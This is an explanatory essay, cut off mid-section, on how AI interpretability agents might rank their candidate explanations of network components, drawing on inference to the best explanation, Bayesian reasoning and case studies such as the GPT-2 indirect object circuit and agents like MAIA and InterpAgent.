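# Ranking the explanations that AI interpretability agents propose: criteria from inference to the best explanation

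## What an interpretability agent claims, and what inference to the best explanation is

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network's outputs are good, so the procedure it uses to complete a sentence is encoded in those weights rather than written by a person. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that researchers can read every weight exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number inside the network, but still cannot explain why it behaves as it does.

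Closing that gap has mostly meant slow work by hand. A researcher looks at some data, guesses what a part of the network does, designs a test and guesses again. An interpretability agent is a language model that takes over this work. It proposes hypotheses about a network's internals, runs experiments on them and revises them. A one-shot pipeline, by contrast, is a fixed procedure in which a language model is given prepared evidence once and writes an explanation. Agents now work at scale. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that made 6,382 calls to its experimental tools across six tasks. The need for such work is growing too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect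 a model's internal activity directly, because models may come to do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

In each round, the agent that Haklay and colleagues built writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain what it has seen. At the end it reports one, so it must rank them somehow, whether or not anyone has spelled out how. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would, if true, explain the evidence better than its rivals.

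### The parts of a network

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To compute these probabilities, it keeps a list of numbers for each token position, and each layer in turn reads those lists and adds to them. An activation is any such intermediate value, or list of values, computed for a particular input. Activations are the raw data of interpretability research, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that a person learns nothing from looking at lists of raw numbers.

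Researchers therefore look for parts that they can study one at a time. A neuron is a single unit whose activation is one number. An attention head carries information from one token position to another. It "attends to" an earlier token to the extent that it draws information from that token's position, but this alone doesn't determine what it writes at the later position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

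Some neurons are hard to describe because they respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. To address this, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They call each direction a feature and treat it as one unit of meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles because researchers can't observe either directly and have to posit them.

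Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes that the detour is necessary, arguing that most neurons in modern models are readable as they stand. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, classified roughly 90% of these sides as having one main job and only 2–4% as not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata concedes that the new figures depend on how far into the weak activations the auditor looks and on what counts as one job. An agent can work with either neurons or features, because both activate on some texts and not on others, and in both cases somebody has to describe which texts those are.

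### The indirect object task

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. The standard example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. To get it, it is enough to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The model rated the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

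Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Three classes do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They pick up the signal and steer the next class of heads away from "John".
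- Name mover heads also act at the end. They attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to into the output.

The evidence on name movers illustrates what a well-supported hypothesis looks like in this field. On average, the heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. The more a head attended to a name, the more it pushed the output toward that name, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues then tested whether the copying was general. They computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five tokens the result most favoured. It was more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, and less than 20% of the time for an average head.

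### Three kinds of claim

"This is a name mover head" sounds like one statement. It packs together several, and they can fail separately.

An activation claim is about what activates a part, such as the texts that activate a neuron or a feature. For an attention head, the nearest equivalent is what it attends to and when. At the end of the sentence, for example, a name mover attends to names that came earlier. An effect claim is about what the part does to the output, for example that a name mover raises the probability of the name it attends to. A circuit claim is about how several parts perform a task together, as in the three steps above, where each class of heads feeds the next.

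A good activation claim may not tell us a component's effect. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two heads that attend to names just as name movers do but write in the opposite direction, so they lower the probability of the name they attend to. They called these heads negative name movers and speculated that the heads help the model hedge against serious mistakes. The description "attends to the names that came earlier" fits both classes equally well, so anyone who ranked hypotheses only by how well they matched attention could not tell whether a head raises or lowers a name's probability.

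Claims about single parts do not simply add up to a claim about the circuit, either. Some heads in the circuit, which Wang and colleagues called backup name movers, do not normally move the name to the output, but start doing so when an experimenter disables the regular name movers. "This head does not copy the name" would fairly describe one of them on an ordinary run, but omit the reason it belongs in the circuit. This is roughly why Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, want explanations that, like those in the life sciences, describe the organised activities of the functionally relevant components. They do not expect one-off explanations of particular outputs to add up to that.

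When an explanation has several steps, matching the network's outputs doesn't show that it matches the network's steps, because two procedures can give the same answers through different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish an explanation whose outputs match the network's from one whose intermediate steps match too. The explanation that the network finds the names and discards the repeated one predicts "Mary" whether or not the network works that way. The work on individual heads is needed to support the stronger claim that the network follows these steps.

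Agents make all three kinds of claim, often in one paragraph. The system that Haklay and colleagues built starts from a list of components already known to belong to a circuit. The agent investigates each component separately and describes its role. A language model then groups the components by comparing these descriptions, and describes what each group does. Because this step involves no new experiments, a mistaken description of one component can carry over into the description of its group.

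### Inference to the best explanation

You come into the kitchen one morning and find a plate, breadcrumbs, an open jar of jam and an empty milk carton. You conclude that a housemate had a midnight snack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) uses this example. The evidence does not entail the conclusion, since a burglar might have eaten there, and you have no statistics about such scenes to rely on. You accept the conclusion because it explains the scene better than a burglar does. Astronomers reasoned the same way when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. They could have given up Newton's theory of gravitation, but an undiscovered planet seemed the better explanation, and they found Neptune.

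The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the first well-known account of such reasoning and called it abduction. In his schema, we observe a surprising fact C, we see that "if A were true, C would be a matter of course", and we conclude only that there is reason to suspect that A is true. Peirce was describing how we arrive at hypotheses to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* points out that his writings on the subject contain no notion of a *best* explanation. They offer little help to an agent with five hypotheses that would each make the data a matter of course.

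Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper, which introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation", made comparison with rival hypotheses central. Harman observed that several hypotheses will usually explain the same evidence, so "one must be able to reject all such alternative hypotheses" before the inference is warranted. The paper has only two sentences on how to reject them, which mention simplicity and a few other considerations without defining them. The book chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* points out that working scientists often settle on a hypothesis with no rival in mind, then run another experiment when a colleague suggests one. Comparison with rivals is therefore a condition for an inference to be warranted, but people (or agents) can draw conclusions without it.

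Peter Lipton did most to turn the slogan into a theory, in a book whose second edition appeared in 2004. He distinguishes potential explanations, which would explain the evidence if they were true, from actual explanations, which are also true. We have to choose among potential explanations, because if we already knew which ones were actual, the inquiry would be over. Lipton writes that we infer that "the best of the available potential explanations is an actual explanation" (quoted in Apologetics 315's *Book Review*, 2010). This is a little too strong, since the best available explanation may still be poor. Lipton's encyclopedia chapter *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2000), which has the same title as the book, adds the condition that the best explanation must also be "sufficiently good".

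Lipton distinguishes two senses in which an explanation can be best. The likeliest explanation is the one most probably true, and the loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. His example is the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power", which is very likely correct but explains almost nothing. Many explanations of this sort can be given for networks. "This head raises the probability of 'Mary' in this sentence" is nearly certain once someone has measured it. "This head copies whichever name it attends to" is lovelier because it would also account for sentences nobody has tried yet, but this broader scope gives it more ways to be wrong.

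Lipton thinks the advice to ignore loveliness and report the likeliest hypothesis is close to empty, because an agent would still need a way to recognise which hypothesis is likeliest. He proposes that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, judging a hypothesis more probable because it would explain more if true. This is a claim about how scientists do reason. Whether loveliness is a reliable guide is a separate and harder question.

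Lipton's other contribution, which matters even more for experiments on networks, is to point out that requests for explanation are often contrastive. We ask why this happened *rather than that*, and the answer depends on the alternative, which he calls the foil. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Roughly, a good answer cites a cause that made the difference between the fact and the foil. Lipton illustrates this with Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who noticed that childbed fever struck mostly in one of his hospital's two maternity wards. Causes common to both wards could not explain the difference, but medical students arriving from autopsies could, because they examined women only in the ward where the fever was more common.

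In the Mary and John example, name movers alone are a weak explanation of why GPT-2 small outputs "Mary" rather than "John", since they would copy "John" just as readily if they attended to it. The heads that steer attention away from the repeated name make the difference. If the question is instead why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "the", the copying of names becomes the main part of the answer. The model's score also depends on the foil. The 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues is how often "Mary" gets a higher probability than "John", while the average probability of the right name, measured against every possible token, was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on its own run of the task, probably because it compared the right name with more than one alternative.

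The experiments also build in a foil. To disable a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its activation with an average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the information that the head is outputting *a* name but removes the information about *which* name, so it is a good way to find out why "Mary" came out rather than another name, but not why a name came out at all. Two hypotheses about a head may look like rivals when they answer questions with different foils. In that case both can be true, and there is no need to rank them. The same applies to an activation claim and an effect claim about one feature.

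### Two descriptions of one feature

Suppose an agent is examining a feature, and every passage in its sample that strongly activates the feature contains the words "so far". The agent writes down two candidate explanations. The short one is "the phrase 'so far'". The longer one is "expressions for the time up to now, such as 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'".

These descriptions are rivals because both are activation claims about the same feature, and they disagree about whether it activates on "to date". If the sample contains no passage with "thus far" or "to date", they fit the evidence equally well. The short description is simpler and commits the agent to nothing it has not seen. The longer one would cover more cases if true, and it suggests a reason for the pattern, which is that the feature responds to a meaning rather than to a particular pair of words.

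More data would help, but it may not settle the matter. Suppose the agent tries the other phrases and finds that the feature activates weakly on "thus far" and only occasionally on "to date". Someone who counts weak activations will see support for the longer description, while someone who cares about strong ones will dismiss the weak ones as noise and conclude that the short description was right. Neither description covers what the feature does to the output. Which is the better explanation, and why?

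## Are better explanations more likely to be true?

Philosophers have mostly tried to say what makes one explanation better than another by listing qualities. The best-known list comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. It gives a good theory five characteristics:

- Accuracy: what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations.
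- Consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories about related matters.
- Scope: its consequences reach far beyond the observations it was designed to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look isolated and confused.
- Fruitfulness: it discloses new phenomena, or unnoticed relations among known ones.

Kuhn did not expect the list to settle many arguments, because scientists can reasonably differ over how to apply each criterion and the criteria conflict. Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Simplicity favoured Copernicus if measured by the number of circles needed to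 explain the broad features of planetary motion, since he needed one per planet and Ptolemy needed two. But calculating a planet's position at a given time took about as much labour in either system.

Kuhn thought accuracy was the most nearly decisive criterion, but each of two rival theories can be more accurate about different facts. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The older phlogiston theory did not, but it could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, so chemists had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

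Kuhn was writing about theory choice in general. Thagard's *The Best Explanation* (1978) applied the same approach to inference to the best explanation. Thagard said the main weakness of this kind of inference was that nobody had specified how to tell which explanation is best, and he proposed three criteria. Consilience is the number of different classes of facts that a theory explains. Simplicity is how few extra assumptions the theory needs to explain them. Analogy is how similar the theory's mechanisms are to ones we already understand. Kuhn's and Thagard's lists both include simplicity but define it differently, so two people could agree to prefer the simpler hypothesis and then choose different ones.

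### A framework for explanations of networks

Such criteria might settle a dispute that has already arisen in interpretability. Two research groups analysed the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but proposed incompatible mechanisms. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses this case to argue that the field needs a systematic way to choose between explanations.

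Their framework sets four conditions that an explanation must meet before anyone judges how good it is. It must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself rather than, for example, the procedure that picks words from the network's output probabilities. It must be ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist inside the model. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it traces a step-by-step chain from cause to effect. Shark attacks predict high ice cream sales, for example, but don't explain them because they don't cause them. Finally, it must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could count against it.

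A description of a single feature only partly meets the third condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's scoring guide gives middle marks to anything that explains one part of a network and could later fit into a full causal account. Most of what interpretability agents write is of this kind.

The framework then takes virtues from four traditions. The Bayesian tradition, which treats belief as a matter of probability, supplies accuracy, precision and prior plausibility. Kuhn's list adds consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. The physicist David Deutsch adds that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. In the nomological tradition, named from the Greek for "law", good explanations appeal to general principles, in this case principles about neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important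 virtues for choosing between valid explanations.

They use the framework to assess four methods. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats a typical member as a stand-in for the rest. It makes testable predictions but describes no causal mechanism. Sparse autoencoders do better because researchers already judge them on accuracy and a form of simplicity. But some of their features barely affect the model's output, and researchers can keep adding features without a clear reason, so the resulting explanations may be easy to vary. Circuits are causal and testable, but researchers usually study them one at a time and give an explanation no credit for reusing components that also serve a related task. Compact proofs turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the network's performance. They are rated the most promising of the four, although in 2025 nobody knew how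 to make them informative for much larger models.

These verdicts are about methods, so they don't help an agent choose among five descriptions of the same feature. All five came from the same sparse autoencoder and therefore get the same verdicts. The agent has to apply the definitions of the virtues to each description.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanatory virtue as a reliable indicator of truth, but for a detailed defence of the claim that their virtues meet this definition, they refer readers to a book by the philosopher Samuel Schindler. Kuhn's list also needs such a defence. In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Sankey objects that Kuhn's values have no epistemic grounding, and wants norms that reliably lead to the truth. Looking at how evidence changes probabilities helps show what could supply this grounding.

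### Where the virtues fit in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once we have evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which we can ignore when comparing hypotheses because it is the same for all of them. To get the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the evidence, we multiply their prior odds by the ratio of their likelihoods.

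Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that the explanatory virtues are parts of this calculation. They take logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition, and then split the likelihood and the prior into smaller terms. The likelihood becomes one term for how well the hypothesis predicts each observation alone, and another, which they call co-explanation, for how well it predicts how the observations go together. The prior becomes a set of terms for simplicity and other qualities we can judge without looking at the data, plus background knowledge that makes the hypothesis more or less plausible. On this view, the main virtues enter the calculation as follows.

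| Virtue | What it asks of a description | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does it fit the evidence so far? | Likelihood |
| Fruitfulness | Does it fit evidence gathered later? | Likelihood of the new evidence |
| Simplicity | Does it posit or assume little? | Prior |
| Consistency with accepted theory | Does it fit what we already know? | Prior |
| Internal consistency | Is it free of contradictions? | Prior, which is zero for a contradiction |
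| Precision | Does it rule out a lot? | Disputed |

Wojtowicz and DeDeo class precision with the qualities that we can judge before seeing data, and say that people may count it as a virtue or a vice. But a precise hypothesis doesn't need a higher prior, because the likelihood already favors it when it is right. The explanation "something to do with time" might give a 50% chance that the feature activates on any passage about time, so its likelihood on one such passage is never more than 0.5. A sharper description that puts 95% on one outcome has a likelihood of 0.95 when it is right, but only 0.05 when it is wrong.

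Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare accuracy to a model's performance on its training data and fruitfulness to its performance on a test set. Bayes' rule gives the same result whichever evidence arrives first, but the order matters in practice because an agent writes its description after looking at some passages and can tailor the wording to fit them. Passages that the agent has not seen are therefore a fairer test.

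The calculation counts each logarithmic term once, so all the terms have equal weight. Wojtowicz and DeDeo treat several familiar errors as wrong weighting. A conspiracy theorist, for example, may give too much credit for tying facts together and too little for simplicity.

### The two descriptions, with numbers

Take the two descriptions of the feature that activates on "so far". The short one is "the phrase 'so far'", and the longer one is "expressions for the time up to now". Suppose that we prefer the short one for its simplicity and give it a prior of 90%, leaving 10% for the longer one. (All the numbers here are invented.)

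Both descriptions fit the first sample equally well, so their likelihoods are equal and the odds stay at nine to one. The preference for the short description comes entirely from the prior, and someone with a different prior would be equally justified in ranking the descriptions differently.

Now the agent tries a passage containing "to date". The feature has an 80% chance of activating if the longer description is right, but only a 5% chance, to allow for noise, if the short one is. It activates, which gives a likelihood ratio of 80 to 5, or 16 to 1, in favour of the longer description. Multiplying by that description's prior odds of 1 to 9 gives 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%. One well-chosen test was enough to outweigh a strong preference for simplicity. With a milder prior of 60% for the short description, the same test would have put the longer one at 91%.

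How the agent collects evidence also affects which description the evidence favours. Suppose it had looked only at the ten passages in a large collection that activate the feature most strongly, and that one in ten of the relevant expressions in that collection is something other than "so far". If the longer description is right and the feature treats all these expressions alike, the chance that all ten passages contain "so far" is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the short description is right, the chance is close to 100%. The same ten passages that looked neutral would then favour the short description by nearly three to one.

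Few agents calculate anything like this. A language model that writes "expressions for the time up to now" does not attach a figure of 80% to it, and different figures could reverse the result. But the example shows which judgements a ranking depends on, even when nobody writes them down.

### Extra credit for explaining well

In the example, simplicity counted once, in the prior. Someone who believes in inference to the best explanation might also want to give the best explanation extra probability after the evidence is in. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science and the leading critic of such inference, argued in 1989 that this would be irrational.

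Suppose that the bonus is six percentage points. After the feature activates on "to date", the longer description is the better explanation, so the bonus raises its probability from 64% to 70%, and the short one's falls to 30%. A bookmaker who knows that someone follows this rule can take money from them. Before the test, the bookmaker pays them $64 for a bet that pays $100 if the longer description is right. If the feature doesn't activate, the bet is cancelled and the $64 is refunded. They should find this fair, because they currently think the longer description has a 64% chance of being right if the feature activates. If it does activate, they will think $70 is a fair price for the same bet, and the bookmaker sells it back to them for that amount. The two bets cancel out, and they have lost $6 whichever description is true.

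A small side bet makes them lose in the other case as well. Before the test, they pay 50 cents for a bet that returns $4 if the feature activates, which is a fair price because they give activation a 12.5% chance. They now lose $2.50 if it activates and 50 cents if it doesn't. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book and usually take it as a sign that the person's probabilities are inconsistent.

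Igor Douven, the main defender of the bonus, does not deny that the bets work, but there are two replies to the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the first, that a loss in one respect may be worth a gain in another. The second is that coherence should be judged for a whole set of rules, including rules for deciding what to bet on, and that a set containing a bonus rule can be coherent.

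Douven, in *The Art of Abduction* (2022), supports the first reply with computer simulations. In one set-up, described in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book, simulated reasoners had to work out a coin's bias from eleven possibilities, ranging from a 0% to a 100% chance of heads in steps of 10%. Some followed Bayes' rule, and others added a bonus for whichever bias best explained the tosses. On average, those who added the bonus were faster to assign the true bias a high probability.

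This is evidence that a rule open to a Dutch book can be useful, but it gives little support to explanatory virtues as guides to truth. With a coin, "best explains the tosses" means little more than "comes closest to the observed share of heads", so the bonus rewards fit a second time and hardly depends on simplicity or scope. A bonus for the leading hypothesis will also push it over a threshold sooner when it is false.

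The dispute may not matter if an agent only ranks its candidates, because the longer description comes first at either 70% or 64%. It matters when the agent stops experimenting once it reaches a set level of confidence, or when the best explanation is not the most probable one. If van Fraassen is right, designers have to build any preference for good explanations into the probabilities before the test. Douven's view would let them add a bonus afterwards, but they would need to show experimentally that it helps with hypotheses about networks and find out how large it should be.

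### Does explaining add any evidence?

In 2013, William Roche and Elliott Sober argued more generally against giving a hypothesis credit for explaining an observation. If H is a hypothesis, O is an observation, and X is the fact that H would explain O if both were true, they claim that P(H | O and X) = P(H | O), so once we have taken account of the observation, learning that the hypothesis would explain it does not change the hypothesis's probability. In their example, if we already know how likely it is that a person with lung cancer smoked, learning that smoking would explain the cancer does not make it any more or less likely that they did.

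A ranking rule built on this view would not ask a language model which description explains the data better and then add the answer to a score that already reflects the probabilities. But the argument rules out this extra credit only where the probabilities are complete, and an agent's probabilities rarely are. If, among descriptions with equal scores for predicting activations, the ones that a judge calls good explanations turn out to be right more often, then the judge's opinion is useful. Roche and Sober could accept this and say that the opinion is useful because of its track record, as a thermometer reading is.

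Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied in 2014 that evidence has weight as well as direction. Imagine two researchers who each think there is an 80% chance that an attention head will copy the next name. The first has only watched it copy eight names out of ten, while the second has also traced how it does so. After three failures in a row, the first researcher's estimate would fall to eight in thirteen, or about 62%, but the second would have grounds to suspect that something was odd about those three cases. The explanation makes the probability more stable but not higher, so it gives no reason to move a candidate up the ranking. The stability is more useful for deciding what to test next, since a hypothesis with a high but unstable probability is a good target for another experiment.

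Two further positions hold that we need not choose between explanatory judgement and Bayesian reasoning, as van Fraassen supposed, because the first can be a way of doing the second. Lipton thought that we use explanatory judgement to set the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. The rule updates probabilities we already have but does not supply the initial ones, which we can base on considerations such as simplicity and unification. On this view, an agent may use explanatory judgement to set priors and likelihoods, so long as it does not count the same quality again at the end.

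The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for this advice. Many Bayesians allow any priors that obey the probability axioms, so a reasoner may already give good explanations even higher priors than Lipton would, for no reason, and it is not clear what that person should change. The evidence on people's explanatory judgement is also mixed. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people sometimes grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations. In other experiments, participants who gave explanatory considerations more weight tended to be more accurate. Because explanatory judgement can help or mislead depending on the setting, it needs checking before it is used to set a prior.

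Leah Henderson's 2014 paper on Bayesianism and inference to the best explanation suggests instead that good explanations will tend to end up more probable even if the priors are set without regard to explanatory quality. The main example is again Copernicus. From Earth, the planets sometimes seem to reverse direction. In the Copernican system, this follows from the core claim that the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Ptolemy's system can reproduce it only with extra circles set in the right way, and many other settings would have produced something else. Ptolemy's system spreads its probability over all those settings, so it gives a lower probability to what astronomers saw. The better explanation therefore has the higher likelihood, without a bonus for explanatory quality or a penalty for complexity.

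Similarly, suppose an agent tests ten new phrases on a feature, and the description "expressions for the time up to now" assigns an 80% chance to each of the ten outcomes that occur. Its likelihood is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A rival description, "an assortment of phrases", doesn't specify which phrases, so it assigns each outcome 50%. The rival is compatible with any result, but its likelihood is about 0.001, roughly a hundred times lower.

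Wojtowicz and DeDeo side with Henderson. If they are right, a ranking rule needs sensible priors and good tests, and a separate term for explanatory quality would count that quality twice. This is the most attractive of these positions for a designer because it replaces a vague judgement with one that experiments can inform. It helps less when the candidates make the same predictions, since then only the priors can separate them.

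### Truth and usefulness

Another of van Fraassen's arguments applies to some virtues more than others. McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness*, summarise it as the claim that explanatory reasoning increases information, and increasing information does not provide confirmation. A more informative theory has more ways to be false. This is plainly right when one theory is the other plus an extra claim, but it doesn't settle cases where neither theory contains the other, as with most rivals.

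The description "the phrase 'so far'" has two possible readings. It could mean that the feature activates on "so far", with no claim about other phrases. The longer description implies this, so the shorter one is at least as probable. It could also mean that the feature activates on "so far" and nothing else. This reading conflicts with the longer description and adds a claim that could be false, so it may be less probable despite being shorter. Sober calls preferring the shorter description the razor of silence in the first case and the razor of denial in the second. Agents seldom specify which reading applies, and a scoring rule that rewards short descriptions treats both the same.

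Cabrera's *Inference to the Best Explanation – An Overview* (2023) recommends assessing the virtues one at a time for this reason. Fit with background knowledge raises the probability of a hypothesis almost by definition, and so does needing fewer unsupported assumptions, other things being equal. Precision, scope and a detailed mechanism all add content, which lowers the probability. They may still be good reasons to test a hypothesis, because a claim that covers more cases can be tested in more ways, but its probability should rise only if it passes those tests.

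The history of science might still show that the virtues lead to truth. William Whewell, who gave consilience its name, thought it did. He said in 1840 that no theory that had unified very different kinds of facts had ever turned out false. Newton's mechanics was the great example, but twentieth-century physics replaced it. Sober adds that we remember the unifying theories that succeeded and forget the ones that scientists abandoned. Cabrera knows of no study that has counted both. Interpretability researchers are better placed than historians to test this, because they can build networks whose workings they know and check how often the more virtuous hypothesis is true.

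Some virtues may be worth having even if they have no connection with truth. Van Fraassen counted simplicity, elegance, scope and unification as pragmatic virtues, which give us reasons to use a theory or work on it whether or not we believe it. An example from Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrates this. Any network's behavior on any input can be explained by listing every calculation the network performs. This explanation is perfectly accurate and meets all four of their conditions for validity, but they reject it as a good explanation because it is far too complex. Its complexity can't be a sign of falsehood, since it is true, but it is no use to a person who wants to understand the network.

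Under a ranking rule that reflects this difference, the agent would use fit, background knowledge and unsupported assumptions to estimate how likely a description is to be correct. It would use brevity and familiar wording only to choose which description to show a reader. In the worked example, the agent could label the feature "so far" in a list that someone will skim, and record beside it that the longer description has a 64% chance of being correct.

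## How agents produce hypotheses, and what happens if none is right

In the worked example, the two descriptions of the "so far" feature had priors of 90% and 10%, which add up to 100% and so leave no probability that both are wrong. An agent that reports whichever candidate ranks first ignores the same possibility. How much this matters depends on where the candidates come from.

### One look at the evidence

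The best-known one-shot pipeline comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes its steps. The pipeline ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, and recorded how strongly every neuron activated on every token. For each neuron, it gave GPT-4 the five excerpts that activated it most, listing each token with its activation. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A separate step scored the description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations on other text.

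The basic procedure therefore gave each of the model's 307,200 neurons a single candidate explanation, based on five extreme examples. The OpenAI team reported that the vast majority of these explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates and described little or nothing of what the neurons cause.

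The layout of the evidence can also affect what a model proposes. Lee and colleagues replaced the list of tokens and activations with ordinary text, followed by the words that had activated the neuron most. When the older model GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the new layout raised their average rating from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. (Five of the authors rated the descriptions without knowing which layout had produced each one.) With GPT-4, the layout made no significant difference.

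OpenAI could raise the explanations' scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measuring the neuron's activations on them and having GPT-4 revise its explanation. But some neurons may have no correct short explanation, either because they respond to many unrelated things or because they represent a concept that people have no word for.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

MAIA, an early agent for image models, does this kind of revision in a loop. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent, which is built on a version of GPT-4 that can read images. MAIA often begins by fetching the 15 images in a large collection that most activate a neuron. It then writes short programs that generate new images or edit existing ones, for example by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt, and measures how the activation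 changes. It updates its hypotheses and repeats these steps until it can give an answer. MAIA did worse when it could use only collected images or only generated ones, probably because it can draw hypotheses from the collected images and use the generated ones to test them one detail at a time.

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from small samples. To reduce the bias, MAIA can ask a fresh copy of its language model to describe the images without seeing the earlier experiments. SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), reviews its first conclusion. In one case it noticed that a model's scores were highest for images of people interacting directly with children, rather than for educational settings in general, and refined its hypotheses. These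 checks help an agent notice that its favourite hypothesis is wrong, but the agent still has to think of a better one.

Haklay and colleagues built an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, that studies components of language models. It receives 20 example sentences from a task and the name of one component. For ten of the sentences, it also receives the component's attention patterns and the results of a "logit lens", which shows the next tokens that the component's output would favour on its own. In each round, the agent analyses the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses, then requests experiments and states the purpose of each. It can write new sentences, repeat the initial measurements on them, or replace the component's activation with one from a different sentence and see how the studied model's output changes. On average, it spent 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls on each component.

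Haklay and colleagues published part of a run on head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the three name movers in the Mary and John circuit. In the round they show, the agent proposed that the head does one of the following:

- It finds the person who is not giving and promotes that name as the recipient.
- It finds whichever person is not acting, regardless of the verb.
- It tracks the first person in a phrase like "Mary and John" and promotes that name if the person is not the subject.
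- It attends to names at particular positions early in the sentence.
- It combines the meaning of giving with the grammar of phrases ending in "to".

The agent then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It eventually concluded that the head identifies the recipient of an action by attending to the person who has not acted.

In Wang and colleagues' explanation, by contrast, head 9.9 only copies the name, and the S-inhibition heads steer its attention. None of the five candidates separates these roles, and all of them say that head 9.9 chooses the name itself. The two accounts predict nearly the same behaviour on ordinary sentences. One could distinguish them by disrupting the S-inhibition heads and checking whether head 9.9 then attends to "John" and copies it. The agent could not have run this test directly, because it had no tool that shows how changing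 one head affects another head's attention.

The agent's instructions also require a "unified hypothesis" that explains the component's role across most of the sentences, which discourages the agent from concluding that the component has no single role. That conclusion might sometimes be right. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in another model, Pythia-160M, a "previous token" head. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages, its strongest attention went to the previous token only 42% of the time.

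### InterpAgent and its two case studies

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that mostly works on features from sparse autoencoders. It starts from one or more descriptions of a feature, which may come from a user, an existing label or the feature's top-activating texts. For each description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the description is right, and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs all 24 through the model and records the activations.

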